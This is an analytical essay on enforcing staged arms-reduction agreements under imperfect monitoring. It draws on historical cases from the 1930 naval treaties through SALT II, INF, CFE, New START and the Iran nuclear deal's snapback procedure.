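δ × (*d* − *q*) × *L* ≥ its gain from cheating

where *L* is what it loses when a suspension begins, counting all later years:

*L* = 2(1 − δᵀ) ÷ [1 − δ(1 − *q*) − *q*δᵀ⁺¹]

The table gives the lowest δ at which each threat works. The last column shows the share of time two completely honest parties would spend suspended.

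| Suspension | Payoff from cheating alone | Minimum δ, perfect monitoring | Minimum δ, with errors | Time honest parties spend suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 1 | None is high enough | 9% |
| Two years | 5 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 16% |
| Three years | 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 23% |
| Permanent | 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | All of it, after about ten years on average |
| One year, smaller steps | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 9% |

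Errors weaken every threat. With large steps, a one-year suspension no longer deters even a party that cares as much about next year as about this one. A longer suspension restores some deterrence but also harms honest parties. Small steps with a short suspension deter best and harm honest parties least, again if the other payoffs stay the same.

A and B can also send inspectors, which the firms in the model cannot do. An alarm can start a short hold on the next cut. If inspectors find training dummies at the depot, the hold ends early and the honest parties lose a few weeks. If they find launchers, the hold continues. Long suspensions then fall mainly on parties that cheated, which is why good inspections are so valuable for a staged schedule.

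### Small concessions and lawful exceptions

Restarting an agreement after a suspension is harder, since each side is waiting for the other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a way round this, which he called graduated reciprocation. One side announces a small concession, invites one in return, and carries out its own on the promised date whether or not the other side has agreed to anything. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side answers firmly but no more than it has to, and then tries again.

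President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Moscow stopped jamming Western broadcasts, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw this as a test of the theory, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and they might have reached a deal anyway. Critics of Osgood also object that a rival can easily dismiss a small, safe concession as propaganda and may see a larger one as weakness. For A and B, the idea fits best at the end of a freeze, when A might scrap ten launchers on an announced date and ask B to open the depot.

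Starting small did well in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, but it has a related weakness. B may have complied with the small cuts only because cheating on them wasn't worth the trouble, and a patient cheat would comply fully until the cuts became large.

Another approach is to let a party break the limits lawfully if it accepts a penalty. Downs and Rocke argued in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) that trade agreements have mild penalties because governments sometimes come under sudden pressure at home to protect an industry. A penalty should be high enough to stop routine cheating, but low enough that a government in real trouble can accept it and stay in the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner made a similar case for escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Using the clause has to carry some penalty, or governments would invoke it all the time.

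An escape clause would also give A less reason to invent a breach, because A could get some relief without claiming one. But the comparison with trade is limited, because an exporter that loses sales to a temporary tariff can be compensated later, whereas a state that falls behind militarily in a crisis may not get that chance. Downs and Rocke themselves warned in a 1996 paper with Peter Barsoom that many treaties have good compliance records because they require little, and that more demanding ones need stronger enforcement.

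### The escalator clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France and Italy didn't accept those limits, so the treaty included an escape clause to protect the three powers if countries not bound by them built more warships.

Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the naval history site NavWeaps, became known as the escalator clause. If a party believed that new ships built by a country outside the agreement had "materially affected" its security, it could exceed its own tonnage limit after telling the other two parties how much it would add, in which category, and why. The other two could then make a "proportionate increase" in the same category. A party could use the clause without accusing another party of a breach or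 getting approval for the increase.

Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. The United States, which had the same limit, announced "very reluctantly" that it would do the same, according to the New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936). Japan's limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. It chose to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, according to *OLD NAVAL VESSELS*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

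But Britain had raised only its destroyer tonnage. An informal statement published by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that Washington did not dispute that Japan could be the "sole judge" of whether it needed more submarines. Washington insisted only that Japan use Article 21 to get them. The press expected American officials to treat the submarines as a separate use of the clause. The Americans also had not settled whether they could answer an increase in light cruisers by building heavy ones. A drafter who allows matching responses should define which responses count as a match.

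The stakes in 1936 were low, because the tonnage limits applied on 31 December, the last day of the treaty. The successor treaty, which the United States, France and Britain signed in March 1936 without Japan, faced a harder test. It limited the size of each ship instead of total tonnage, capping battleships at 35,000 tons.

Article 25 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) allowed a party to exceed the size limits if a country outside the treaty built or ordered a ship that broke them. The party had to give notice of exactly what it planned, and all the parties then had to consult on keeping the departure as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, each party was free to act, subject to anything they had agreed. Under another article, a party could not use ships that another party had built within the limits as a reason to change its own building programme.

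By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, as Time noted. On 5 February the three governments asked Tokyo about its plans and warned that without explicit assurances they would have to treat the reports as authentic, according to a chronology on ibiblio, an online library. Japan refused to give details, saying the request unfairly implied that it was violating treaties it had never signed, as Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED* reported. Britain then announced that it had "no alternative" but to regard the reports as substantially correct, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *NAVAL FORCE* (1938), and the United States sent a similar notice.

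The three parties used the waiting period to bargain over a new limit. French officials wanted the departure as narrow as possible. According to an American telegram published by the Office of the Historian, they feared that other European navies would also build bigger ships if there were no new ceiling. On 30 June the parties signed a protocol that raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

The inference was right here, although a refusal to answer is usually weak evidence. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. The new ceiling was still far below that, but it kept the three parties from racing one another, which was probably the most the clause could do against a state outside the treaty.

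The clause needs some changes before A and B can use it for a claim of breach. A could notify B that it will keep 60 of the 100 launchers due for scrapping, and explain why. In the naval treaties the other parties could match an increase because they had done nothing wrong. But if B really is hiding 60 launchers, an immediate right to match A would let it lawfully keep 60 more. B should gain the right to match only if inspectors clear B and A still hasn't scrapped the extra launchers.

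### Reagan and the SALT II limits

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The US Senate never approved it, and it never came into force. In 1982 Reagan decided to keep to its limits anyway, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, as he recalled in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986).

By 1985 Reagan's administration had accused Moscow of several violations, including testing a prohibited new missile and encrypting data from missile tests. In June Reagan still chose to go what he called the extra mile. A new Ohio-class submarine was about to put the United States over one of the limits, so he had an older Poseidon submarine dismantled to stay within it. He promised a "proportionate" response to uncorrected Soviet violations and said he would decide about later milestones case by case, according to the Reagan Library (1985). Moscow accused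 him of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that the president wanted Moscow to correct its violations, reverse its military build-up and negotiate seriously in Geneva. Only the first was a matter of compliance. SALT II didn't require the Soviet Union to reverse its whole build-up, and each side could decide for itself whether the other was negotiating seriously. Moscow could therefore have corrected every violation without meeting Reagan's conditions.

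According to a White House memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan tentatively decided in the spring of 1986 to dismantle two more Poseidon submarines, but also to announce that the United States would exceed the SALT II limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead systems in November. On 27 May he announced that the Soviet threat, not "standards contained in the SALT structure", would determine American forces in future. The United States was still within the limits, but the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the White House put much more stress on the coming violation. In July Washington offered to discuss the decision in the Standing Consultative Commission. The United States exceeded the limit on 28 November, when another bomber carrying cruise missiles entered service.

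The administration defended this as a refusal to accept a "double standard of compliance", a phrase in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. The defense has some merit. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, and a government can hardly observe limits forever if it believes its rival is breaking them. But Reagan had promised a proportionate response, and he chose a release from all the limits. He did not tie it to particular violations or list the corrections that would bring the limits back.

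The damage turned out to be small. Moscow said in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being, and the two governments went on to negotiate new treaties. The same administration got a better result over the radar at Krasnoyarsk. It stayed in the ABM Treaty, withheld one future agreement and asked specifically for the radar to be dismantled, so Moscow knew exactly what it had to do. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a radar is easier to dismantle than a missile programme and the Soviet leadership was changing.

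### How suspended steps resume

Many agreements set out how to suspend an obligation but include little about how to restore it. The 1936 naval treaty let a party at war suspend its duties and required the parties to consult after the war about a date for resuming them. Britain used the suspension clause on 3 September 1939, in a note reproduced by the State Department (1939). The treaty expired in 1942, during the war, so the parties never had to consult about a date for resuming their duties.

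A schedule should start with a cure period, the time B has to explain or correct its conduct before consequences follow. The length of this period should depend on the work involved. B can correct a misfiled declaration in two weeks, but may need three months to destroy 60 launchers under inspection. If A's next cut is due before the cure period ends, A should be able to postpone the cut until then.

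If a cure only required a cheat to hand over what the inspectors found, it would lose nothing by trying, and Iklé's problem would return. With an 80% detection rate, the penalty on top of that has to be worth a quarter of the gain. If every launcher is worth about the same, B might have to destroy the 60 launchers and 15 more from its declared force. The extra 15 should not apply if B reports the launchers before anyone accuses it. Otherwise an official who discovers an old violation has good reason to keep quiet.

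The agreement also has to say what proves that B has corrected the breach. Inspectors could count the 60 launchers, watch their destruction and check a few similar depots for more. A should have to name the evidence it wants when it makes its complaint, so that it can't keep adding demands. If B is innocent, the test should concern the objects in the photograph, because B can show that they are dummies but can never prove that it has no hidden launchers anywhere. Once the inspectors confirm the correction or clear B, the hold should end without another vote, which A or its allies could use to prolong it.

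The two sides must also decide how to handle the time lost to a hold. Suppose the hold lasted all of year three, so both sides still have 800 launchers when they should have 700. The simplest rule moves every later deadline back by a year. Scrapyards then don't have to work faster, but a false accuser gets exactly the delay it may have wanted. The alternative is to catch up. If both sides were to scrap 200 launchers in one step, whichever went first could fall 200 behind. They could instead make four cuts of 50, one every three months with a review after each, and both would be down to 600 by the end of year four, as originally scheduled.

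If nobody could have avoided a delay, the parties can simply move the deadlines. After a false accusation, they should catch up, with A making the first cut of 50. After a real breach, B should go first, and A should follow once inspectors have confirmed B's cut.

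## Suspension on one side's finding in the INF, CFE and New START treaties

Three treaties between Russia and Western governments broke down over compliance disputes that no court or council settled. The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles, the CFE Treaty limited conventional forces in Europe, and New START limited long-range nuclear weapons. In each case, a party suspended the treaty based on its own finding, and the treaty never returned to full operation.

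The parties had finished the agreed reductions before these disputes led to suspension. They suspended standing limits rather than a reduction schedule still in progress, so an accuser could wait without much harm, as the United States had over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Hurd and Chachko (2018), in *U.S. Withdrawal From the INF Treaty*, count 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles destroyed by May 1991. Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, note that the treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended in May 2001. After that the United States had to rely mostly on its own intelligence.

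In July 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but published few details. It had raised the matter privately in 2013. An American official first identified the missile as the 9M729 in November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. The US government explained its technical case a year later.

The INF Treaty allowed tests of longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if the missiles were meant for ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each series of tests could look lawful by itself, but if the missile was the same in both, together they showed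 that Russia could launch it over a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

Outsiders could follow this reasoning but couldn't check whether the missile was the same. The State Department said it had given Moscow the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests, but it told the public much less. NATO at first said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment" if Russia gave no credible answer, then fully endorsed the American finding in December 2018.

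The two governments discussed the missile in 2016 and 2017 in the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's consultative body. These were the commission's first meetings since 2003, according to Hurd and Chachko. Russia denied any breach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump to Withdraw the United States* counted more than 30 meetings of all kinds over nearly six years. Russia publicly acknowledged the missile only in November 2018, according to The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018). Russia said that the missile complied with the treaty and that Washington had invented the charge to learn more about Russian technology.

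On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. Xiouri's *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* gives a likely reason for using both procedures. The treaty had more than two parties after the Soviet Union broke up, so under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the United States, acting alone, could suspend the treaty but not terminate it. To leave, it needed the treaty's withdrawal clause, which let each party judge for itself whether "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

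Xiouri also points out a problem with the American wording. The United States said it was suspending "its obligations", but a valid suspension would also have released Russia from its obligations towards the United States. For the next six months, the United States demanded compliance with the ban that, on its own legal theory, Russia no longer owed it. Russia would have remained bound if the United States had taken a countermeasure instead.

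Russia had tried to answer the charge on 23 January 2019, ten days before the deadline, by displaying the missile's container and launcher near Moscow. Its officers said the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, slightly less than an older missile, because its warhead was heavier. American officials had already rejected the idea of a display, since nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its container.

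They were right about that, but their terms gave Russia no way to clear itself if it was complying. The United States wanted Russia to destroy every 9M729, along with the launchers and associated equipment. If the missile's range really was 480 kilometres, Russia would have had to scrap a lawful weapon. The two sides might have learned more from an inspection of the engine and fuel tank, though Russia would have had to reveal a good deal about the design.

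Russia also said that American target missiles and armed drones broke the treaty, and that the launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States published a detailed rebuttal in 2017. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, using a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The Pentagon said the configuration was different. The test made the Russian complaint harder to dismiss, though it didn't prove that the Romanian site had broken the treaty.

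President Putin had suspended Russia's participation on the same day the United States suspended its own, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. He then promised not to deploy missiles the treaty had banned in any region until American ones arrived there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. NATO gave the promise little weight because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

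On 4 August 2025 Russia dropped its moratorium on deploying short- and intermediate-range missiles. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short, intermediate-range missiles* quotes a Russian foreign ministry statement that American missiles were on their way to Europe and the Asia-Pacific. The moratorium had never included inspections, and Russia alone decided when the condition for keeping it had failed.

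### Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty

Russia's complaint in 2007 was about NATO's enlargement, its members' refusal to ratify an updated CFE Treaty, and American military plans in Europe, not hidden weapons. The original treaty had divided its limits between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but several former Warsaw Pact states had since joined NATO. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with limits for each country. Russia ratified it, but NATO governments refused to until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the 1999 summit in Istanbul. Russia regarded that promise as separate from the treaty. It also objected to American plans for bases in Romania and Bulgaria and missile defences in central Europe.

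The relevant facts in the CFE dispute were mostly public, so better monitoring would not have helped. At Russia's request, the parties held an emergency conference in Vienna in June 2007, but they reached no agreement. In July Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia gave about 150 days' notice, the period the treaty required for withdrawal.

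The CFE Treaty had no clause on suspension. Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty*, written in April 2007 when Putin first raised the idea, found no legal basis for suspension, since missile defences in Europe did not obviously violate any provision of the treaty, let alone an essential one. A commenter suggested that Russia might claim a material breach, impossibility of performance or a fundamental change of circumstances, but was sceptical of all three.

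Suspension isn't always milder than withdrawal for the other parties. A state that withdraws gives up its seat and its access to information. When Russia suspended the CFE treaty, it stopped accepting inspections and supplying the required data, but it kept attending the treaty's consultative group and receiving data from NATO countries. This weakens the argument that a right to withdraw must include a right to suspend as a milder step.

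NATO governments kept carrying out the treaty for four years while they looked for a compromise. In November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop meeting its obligations to give Russia data and accept Russian inspections of American forces. It would keep meeting its obligations to the other parties and stay within the numerical limits. It also promised to tell Russia voluntarily about major changes to its forces in Europe, and to resume carrying out the treaty in full if Russia did. Other NATO members took similar steps.

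A weapons limit is hard to suspend towards one party alone. The United States avoided this problem by withholding only data and access, which it could give to some parties and refuse to others. But the penalty for Russia was probably light, because Belarus, a close Russian ally, was still entitled to the data, and Russia had already shown that it could do without inspections of NATO bases.

This arrangement lasted 12 years. The other parties continued to inspect one another but had no treaty data or inspections to help them follow Russia's build-up before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia formally left the treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend it. The American suspension took effect on 7 December. The United States said that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, also a party to the treaty, had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

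### New START without inspections

New START gave the United States and Russia seven years to reduce their forces. From 5 February 2018, each could have no more than 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. In March 2020, the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of the pandemic.

The United States tried to resume New START inspections in August 2022, but Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. The treaty allowed exemptions, but according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), the United States read the clause as covering specific conditions at specific sites, while Russia applied it to the whole country. Russia argued that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States said it was ready to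 receive them. As the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) notes, Russia had not asked to send a team since February 2020, so it had not tested whether the restrictions would keep its inspectors out.

The governments were due to discuss the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission in November 2022, but Russia called off the session four days beforehand and refused to set another date. In January 2023 the United States found Russia non-compliant for blocking inspections and for failing to hold the meeting. Nobody disputed that the inspections and the meeting had not taken place. The United States did not allege a material breach or suspend anything.

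On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. The Russian foreign ministry said that the United States was in material breach, and that American efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. It also accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's limits. Russia had long complained that it could not confirm that some American submarine launch tubes and bombers were permanently unable to carry nuclear weapons. The American total for 1 March was 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed, so the United States would have been over the limit if even one of the disputed tubes or bombers should have been counted. The United States rejected the charge.

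The United States called the suspension legally invalid. On this view Russia was still bound, and every missed notification was a further breach. Washington responded in steps:

| Date in 2023 | What the United States withheld |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Its twice-yearly database of forces and facilities |
| 1 June | Notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers |
| 1 June | Visas and flight clearances for Russian inspectors |
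| 1 June | Technical data from missile tests |

The State Department called these steps proportionate and reversible countermeasures. It told Russia about them beforehand and offered to undo them if Russia complied. In May it published the overall US totals, a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia. The United States kept notifying Russia of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from the 1980s. Both governments said they would keep to New START's numerical limits.

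Russia probably stayed within the New START limits in 2024, or came close. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not go far over any limit that year. But Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the maximum, so a small increase could have put it over.

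American satellites could not count those warheads, because they sit inside the missiles. Under the treaty, Russia had to declare how many warheads each missile at an inspected base carried, and American inspectors could then check one missile of their choice. Without these checks, the United States could neither find Russia in breach nor certify that it was complying. Washington called this a "serious compliance concern", although it did not conclude that the non-compliance threatened American security.

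New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but that President Trump did not take up the offer. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said he could hardly imagine an informal extension.

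No binding agreement has replaced New START. In August, six months after it expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reported that the United States and Russia were holding no dialogue on the subject. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits. Trump wants any new treaty to include China, but China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first. Those two countries have more than 5,000 warheads each, while China has an estimated 600 or so.

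### Whether partial suspension preserved more

Partial suspension appears to have preserved more than full suspension did. New START's numerical limits roughly held for three years after Russia stopped accepting the treaty's checks, and the other CFE parties kept inspecting one another for more than a decade. The full suspension of the INF Treaty and the withdrawal from it left only a Russian promise that other governments could not verify.

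But the choice of response is only part of the explanation. Both sides had reasons to keep New START's limits, since a build-up would have been expensive and each would have expected the other to match it. Most NATO countries were well below their CFE limits anyway. By 2019, though, Russia had deployed the missile that the INF Treaty banned, and American planners wanted similar missiles for Asia, so a partial suspension probably wouldn't have saved the INF ban for long.

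Partial suspension also did more to preserve the limits than to preserve each side's knowledge of whether the other was observing them. American officials knew less about Russia's warheads with each year without declarations and inspections. The American countermeasures could not restore that knowledge, and they reduced what Russia knew about American forces. The loss of knowledge was tolerable because the limit was fixed, so neither side had to decide whether to scrap more weapons.

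A staged schedule depends more on current information. If A responds to a suspected breach by expelling B's inspectors, B loses its grounds for making the next cut, and both sides have less evidence to settle the dispute. A would do better to withhold its next cut and let inspections continue. The American countermeasures made sense in 2023 because Russia had already closed its own sites, and letting Russia inspect alone would have rewarded it for doing so. An agreement could state that a party may withhold inspections only after the other has refused them.

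New START set standing limits, so Russia could suspend the treaty and still keep to them by doing nothing. B can't do the same while a schedule is running, because keeping its promise means destroying another 100 launchers. If A and B both suspended the schedule but kept to the existing limits, the result would be a freeze.

Even a freeze would have needed interim ceilings, which New START, unlike START I, did not have. If Russia had suspended New START in 2014 and promised to respect the limits in force, the promise would have restricted it very little, because the central limits did not take effect until 2018.

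### Whether breach was the cause or the occasion

One way to tell whether a breach caused a suspension is to look at what the suspending party asked for before it would resume. If it asked only for what the other side owed under the treaty, the breach was probably the main reason. A party that asked for much more probably wanted a different treaty or none.

| Measure | What the party wanted | Did the other side owe this under the treaty? |
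|---|---|---|
| Russia suspends CFE, 2007 | Ratification of the adapted treaty, limits on the Baltic states, and fewer restrictions on Russian forces near its borders | No |
| United States stops performing CFE towards Russia, 2011 | Russian data and inspections | Yes |
| United States suspends INF, 2019 | Destruction of the 9M729, and in Trump's public remarks an end to Chinese missiles too | Yes for the 9M729, if the finding was right; no for China |
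| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | An end to American support for Ukraine, and British and French participation in arms talks | No |
| United States withholds New START data and access, 2023 | Russian data, inspections and meetings | Yes |

Russia's two suspensions look like attempts to use a treaty to obtain something else. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* gives Putin's two conditions for resuming New START, and neither concerned visas for inspectors. Russia had some real grievances in 2007, when the CFE Treaty no longer matched the alliances in Europe. But when a treaty becomes unfair to one party, that is a reason to renegotiate or withdraw, and the unfairness doesn't show that anyone has broken the treaty.

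The INF case is harder because the breach was very probably real. The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after its 2014 finding, and a policy review in late 2017 still favoured diplomacy. On 20 October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave. He said it would develop the banned missiles until both Russia and China agreed to stop, so Russia could have destroyed every 9M729 missile without meeting his condition. Pompeo did not declare a material breach and set the 60-day deadline until six weeks later. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had called for withdrawal in 2014, partly because the treaty did not bind China.

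The breach was therefore mainly the occasion for the American withdrawal, though it made withdrawing much easier. Trump's October announcement had dismayed European allies, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). By February NATO supported the withdrawal, and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany called the treaty's collapse "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations. The allies would very likely not have agreed if Washington had cited only China. The months between the announcement and the formal notice also gave Washington time to present Russia's conduct, rather than American plans, as the reason for leaving.

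Russia breached the INF Treaty instead of leaving it. In 2005 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, raised with American officials the possibility of leaving, and Russia later asked whether the two countries might end the treaty together. The United States declined. Russia could have withdrawn openly with six months' notice, so Finke's warning that a state with too little freedom to leave may cheat instead doesn't explain this case. According to Anderson and Nelson, Russia chose to develop the missile secretly after other countries refused to join the ban. The secrecy kept the United States bound during development and let Russia avoid the blame for ending the treaty.

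Breach played a smaller part in the end of New START, which expired on schedule. Trump complained that Russia had "grossly violated" the treaty, but his officials gave other reasons for not extending its limits. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that an extension would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible, because the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. If Russia had returned to inspections in 2025, that might have weakened the case for letting the limits lapse, but it would not have answered either objection.

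If an accuser must state its demands in its complaint, a review body can apply the test in the table and strike out any demand that the agreement doesn't support. That would have quickly exposed Russia's position in 2007 and 2023. It would have worked less well against the United States in 2019, because the United States asked only for the destruction of the 9M729 in its formal notice, and Trump raised the demand about China only in public remarks.

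## The Iran nuclear deal and the automatic return of sanctions

Unlike those three treaties, the Iran nuclear deal specified in advance what would follow a finding of breach. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If any of the six governments complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This is the best-known example of a snapback.

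### The calendar

The Iran nuclear deal is officially called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA. The UN Security Council endorsed it on 20 July 2015 in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which reproduces its text. The deal set four main dates.

| Milestone | When | What Iran owed | What the others owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 90 days after the resolution (18 October 2015) | Prepare its cuts, and tell the IAEA it would accept wider inspections | Prepare the legal acts that would lift sanctions |
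| Implementation Day | When the IAEA had verified Iran's first measures (16 January 2016) | Cap enrichment at 3.67% and its stockpile at 300 kg, run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, and disable the core of the Arak reactor | Lift the main EU and American nuclear sanctions, and end seven UN resolutions |
| Transition Day | Eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA found all nuclear material in peaceful use (18 October 2023) | Seek ratification of the wider inspections | The EU would lift more sanctions, and the United States would seek to repeal its sanctions laws |
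| Termination Day | Ten years after Adoption Day (18 October 2025), unless the old UN sanctions had returned | No new step | The EU would lift the rest, and the Security Council would close the case |

The first exchange depended on IAEA verification, and the later ones were scheduled by date. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* (2015) explains that Adoption Day only started the preparations and that Iran would get sanctions relief once the IAEA had checked the work.

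The snapback was due to expire on Termination Day, but some of Iran's limits would last longer. The cap on enrichment ran for 15 years from Implementation Day, until January 2031, so no automatic penalty would have protected it for its last five years.

### From a complaint to the return of sanctions

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal, together with Resolution 2231, set out the dispute procedure.

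| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A Joint Commission of all the participants discusses the complaint | 15 days, or longer if all agree |
| Foreign ministers review it, a three-member Advisory Board gives a non-binding opinion, or both | 15 days, which the ministers can extend if all agree |
| The Joint Commission considers the Board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
| The complaining state may stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both | No deadline |
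| The Security Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted | Within 30 days of the notification |
| If it has adopted no such resolution, six of the old UN resolutions apply again | Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day |

Without extensions, a complaint could bring the sanctions back in 65 days. If no member of the Council submitted a draft resolution within ten days, its president had to submit one, so nobody could stop the process by refusing to do so.

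Only the complaining state had to be convinced that there was a breach. It could take the issue to the Council if the issue remained unresolved "to the satisfaction of the complaining participant" and the state considered it "significant non-performance", a term the deal does not define. The Joint Commission normally decided by consensus and Iran had a vote, so the Commission could not find against Iran without Iran's agreement.

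The one important exception was inspectors' access to suspected sites, which five of the eight participants could decide. In 2015 the United States, the three European governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left, the other four would have needed a vote from one of those three.

### Why one state could control the outcome

Ordinarily, a state that wants UN sanctions has to propose them, and Russia or China can veto the proposal. Under Resolution 2231, the Council instead voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. If France complained and the other fourteen members all wanted to keep the sanctions lifted, France could veto the resolution, and the sanctions would return. Russia could not prevent this by voting against the resolution, because its veto would also end the relief. Germany had no veto, but it could rely on an ally to use one.

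The automatic return of sanctions prevented a Russian or Chinese veto, but it left the deal without a neutral finding of breach. The IAEA could report how much uranium Iran held, but no independent body had to decide whether the excess was significant or whether Iran had a lawful excuse. The Security Council would not vote on those questions either.

The accuser could call off the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue was resolved. After the 30 days, lifting the restored sanctions would take an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The resolution that created this process notes Iran's statement that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, so using the snapback would probably end the deal.

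### The American exit and Iran's reductions

President Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions without using the dispute procedure. He objected mainly that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump could still have alleged a breach and vetoed the resolution to continue sanctions relief, and nobody would have had the authority to reject his claim on the facts. He didn't need to, because Washington could restore American sanctions by itself, and foreign companies that defied them risked losing the American market.

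Iran stayed within the limits for another year. Then, on 8 May 2019, it stopped observing the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water and gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its banking and oil trade. If they did not, it said, it would also stop complying with the limit on enrichment levels and the agreed redesign of the Arak reactor. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) reports that Iran's atomic energy chief was already talking about 20% enrichment at Fordow, a site where the deal banned enrichment for 15 years.

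Iran based its reduction of commitments on paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Fact Sheet on Iran's Reduction of Some JCPOA Commitments* (2019) also argued that Iran could no longer observe the stockpile caps, because it had stayed below them by exporting its surplus and new American sanctions blocked those exports.

Paragraph 26 of the deal gave Iran some support, since it records that Iran would treat a return of American or European sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Crisis Group interpreted Iran's first steps as minimal retaliation, meant to preserve the deal until the 2020 American election.

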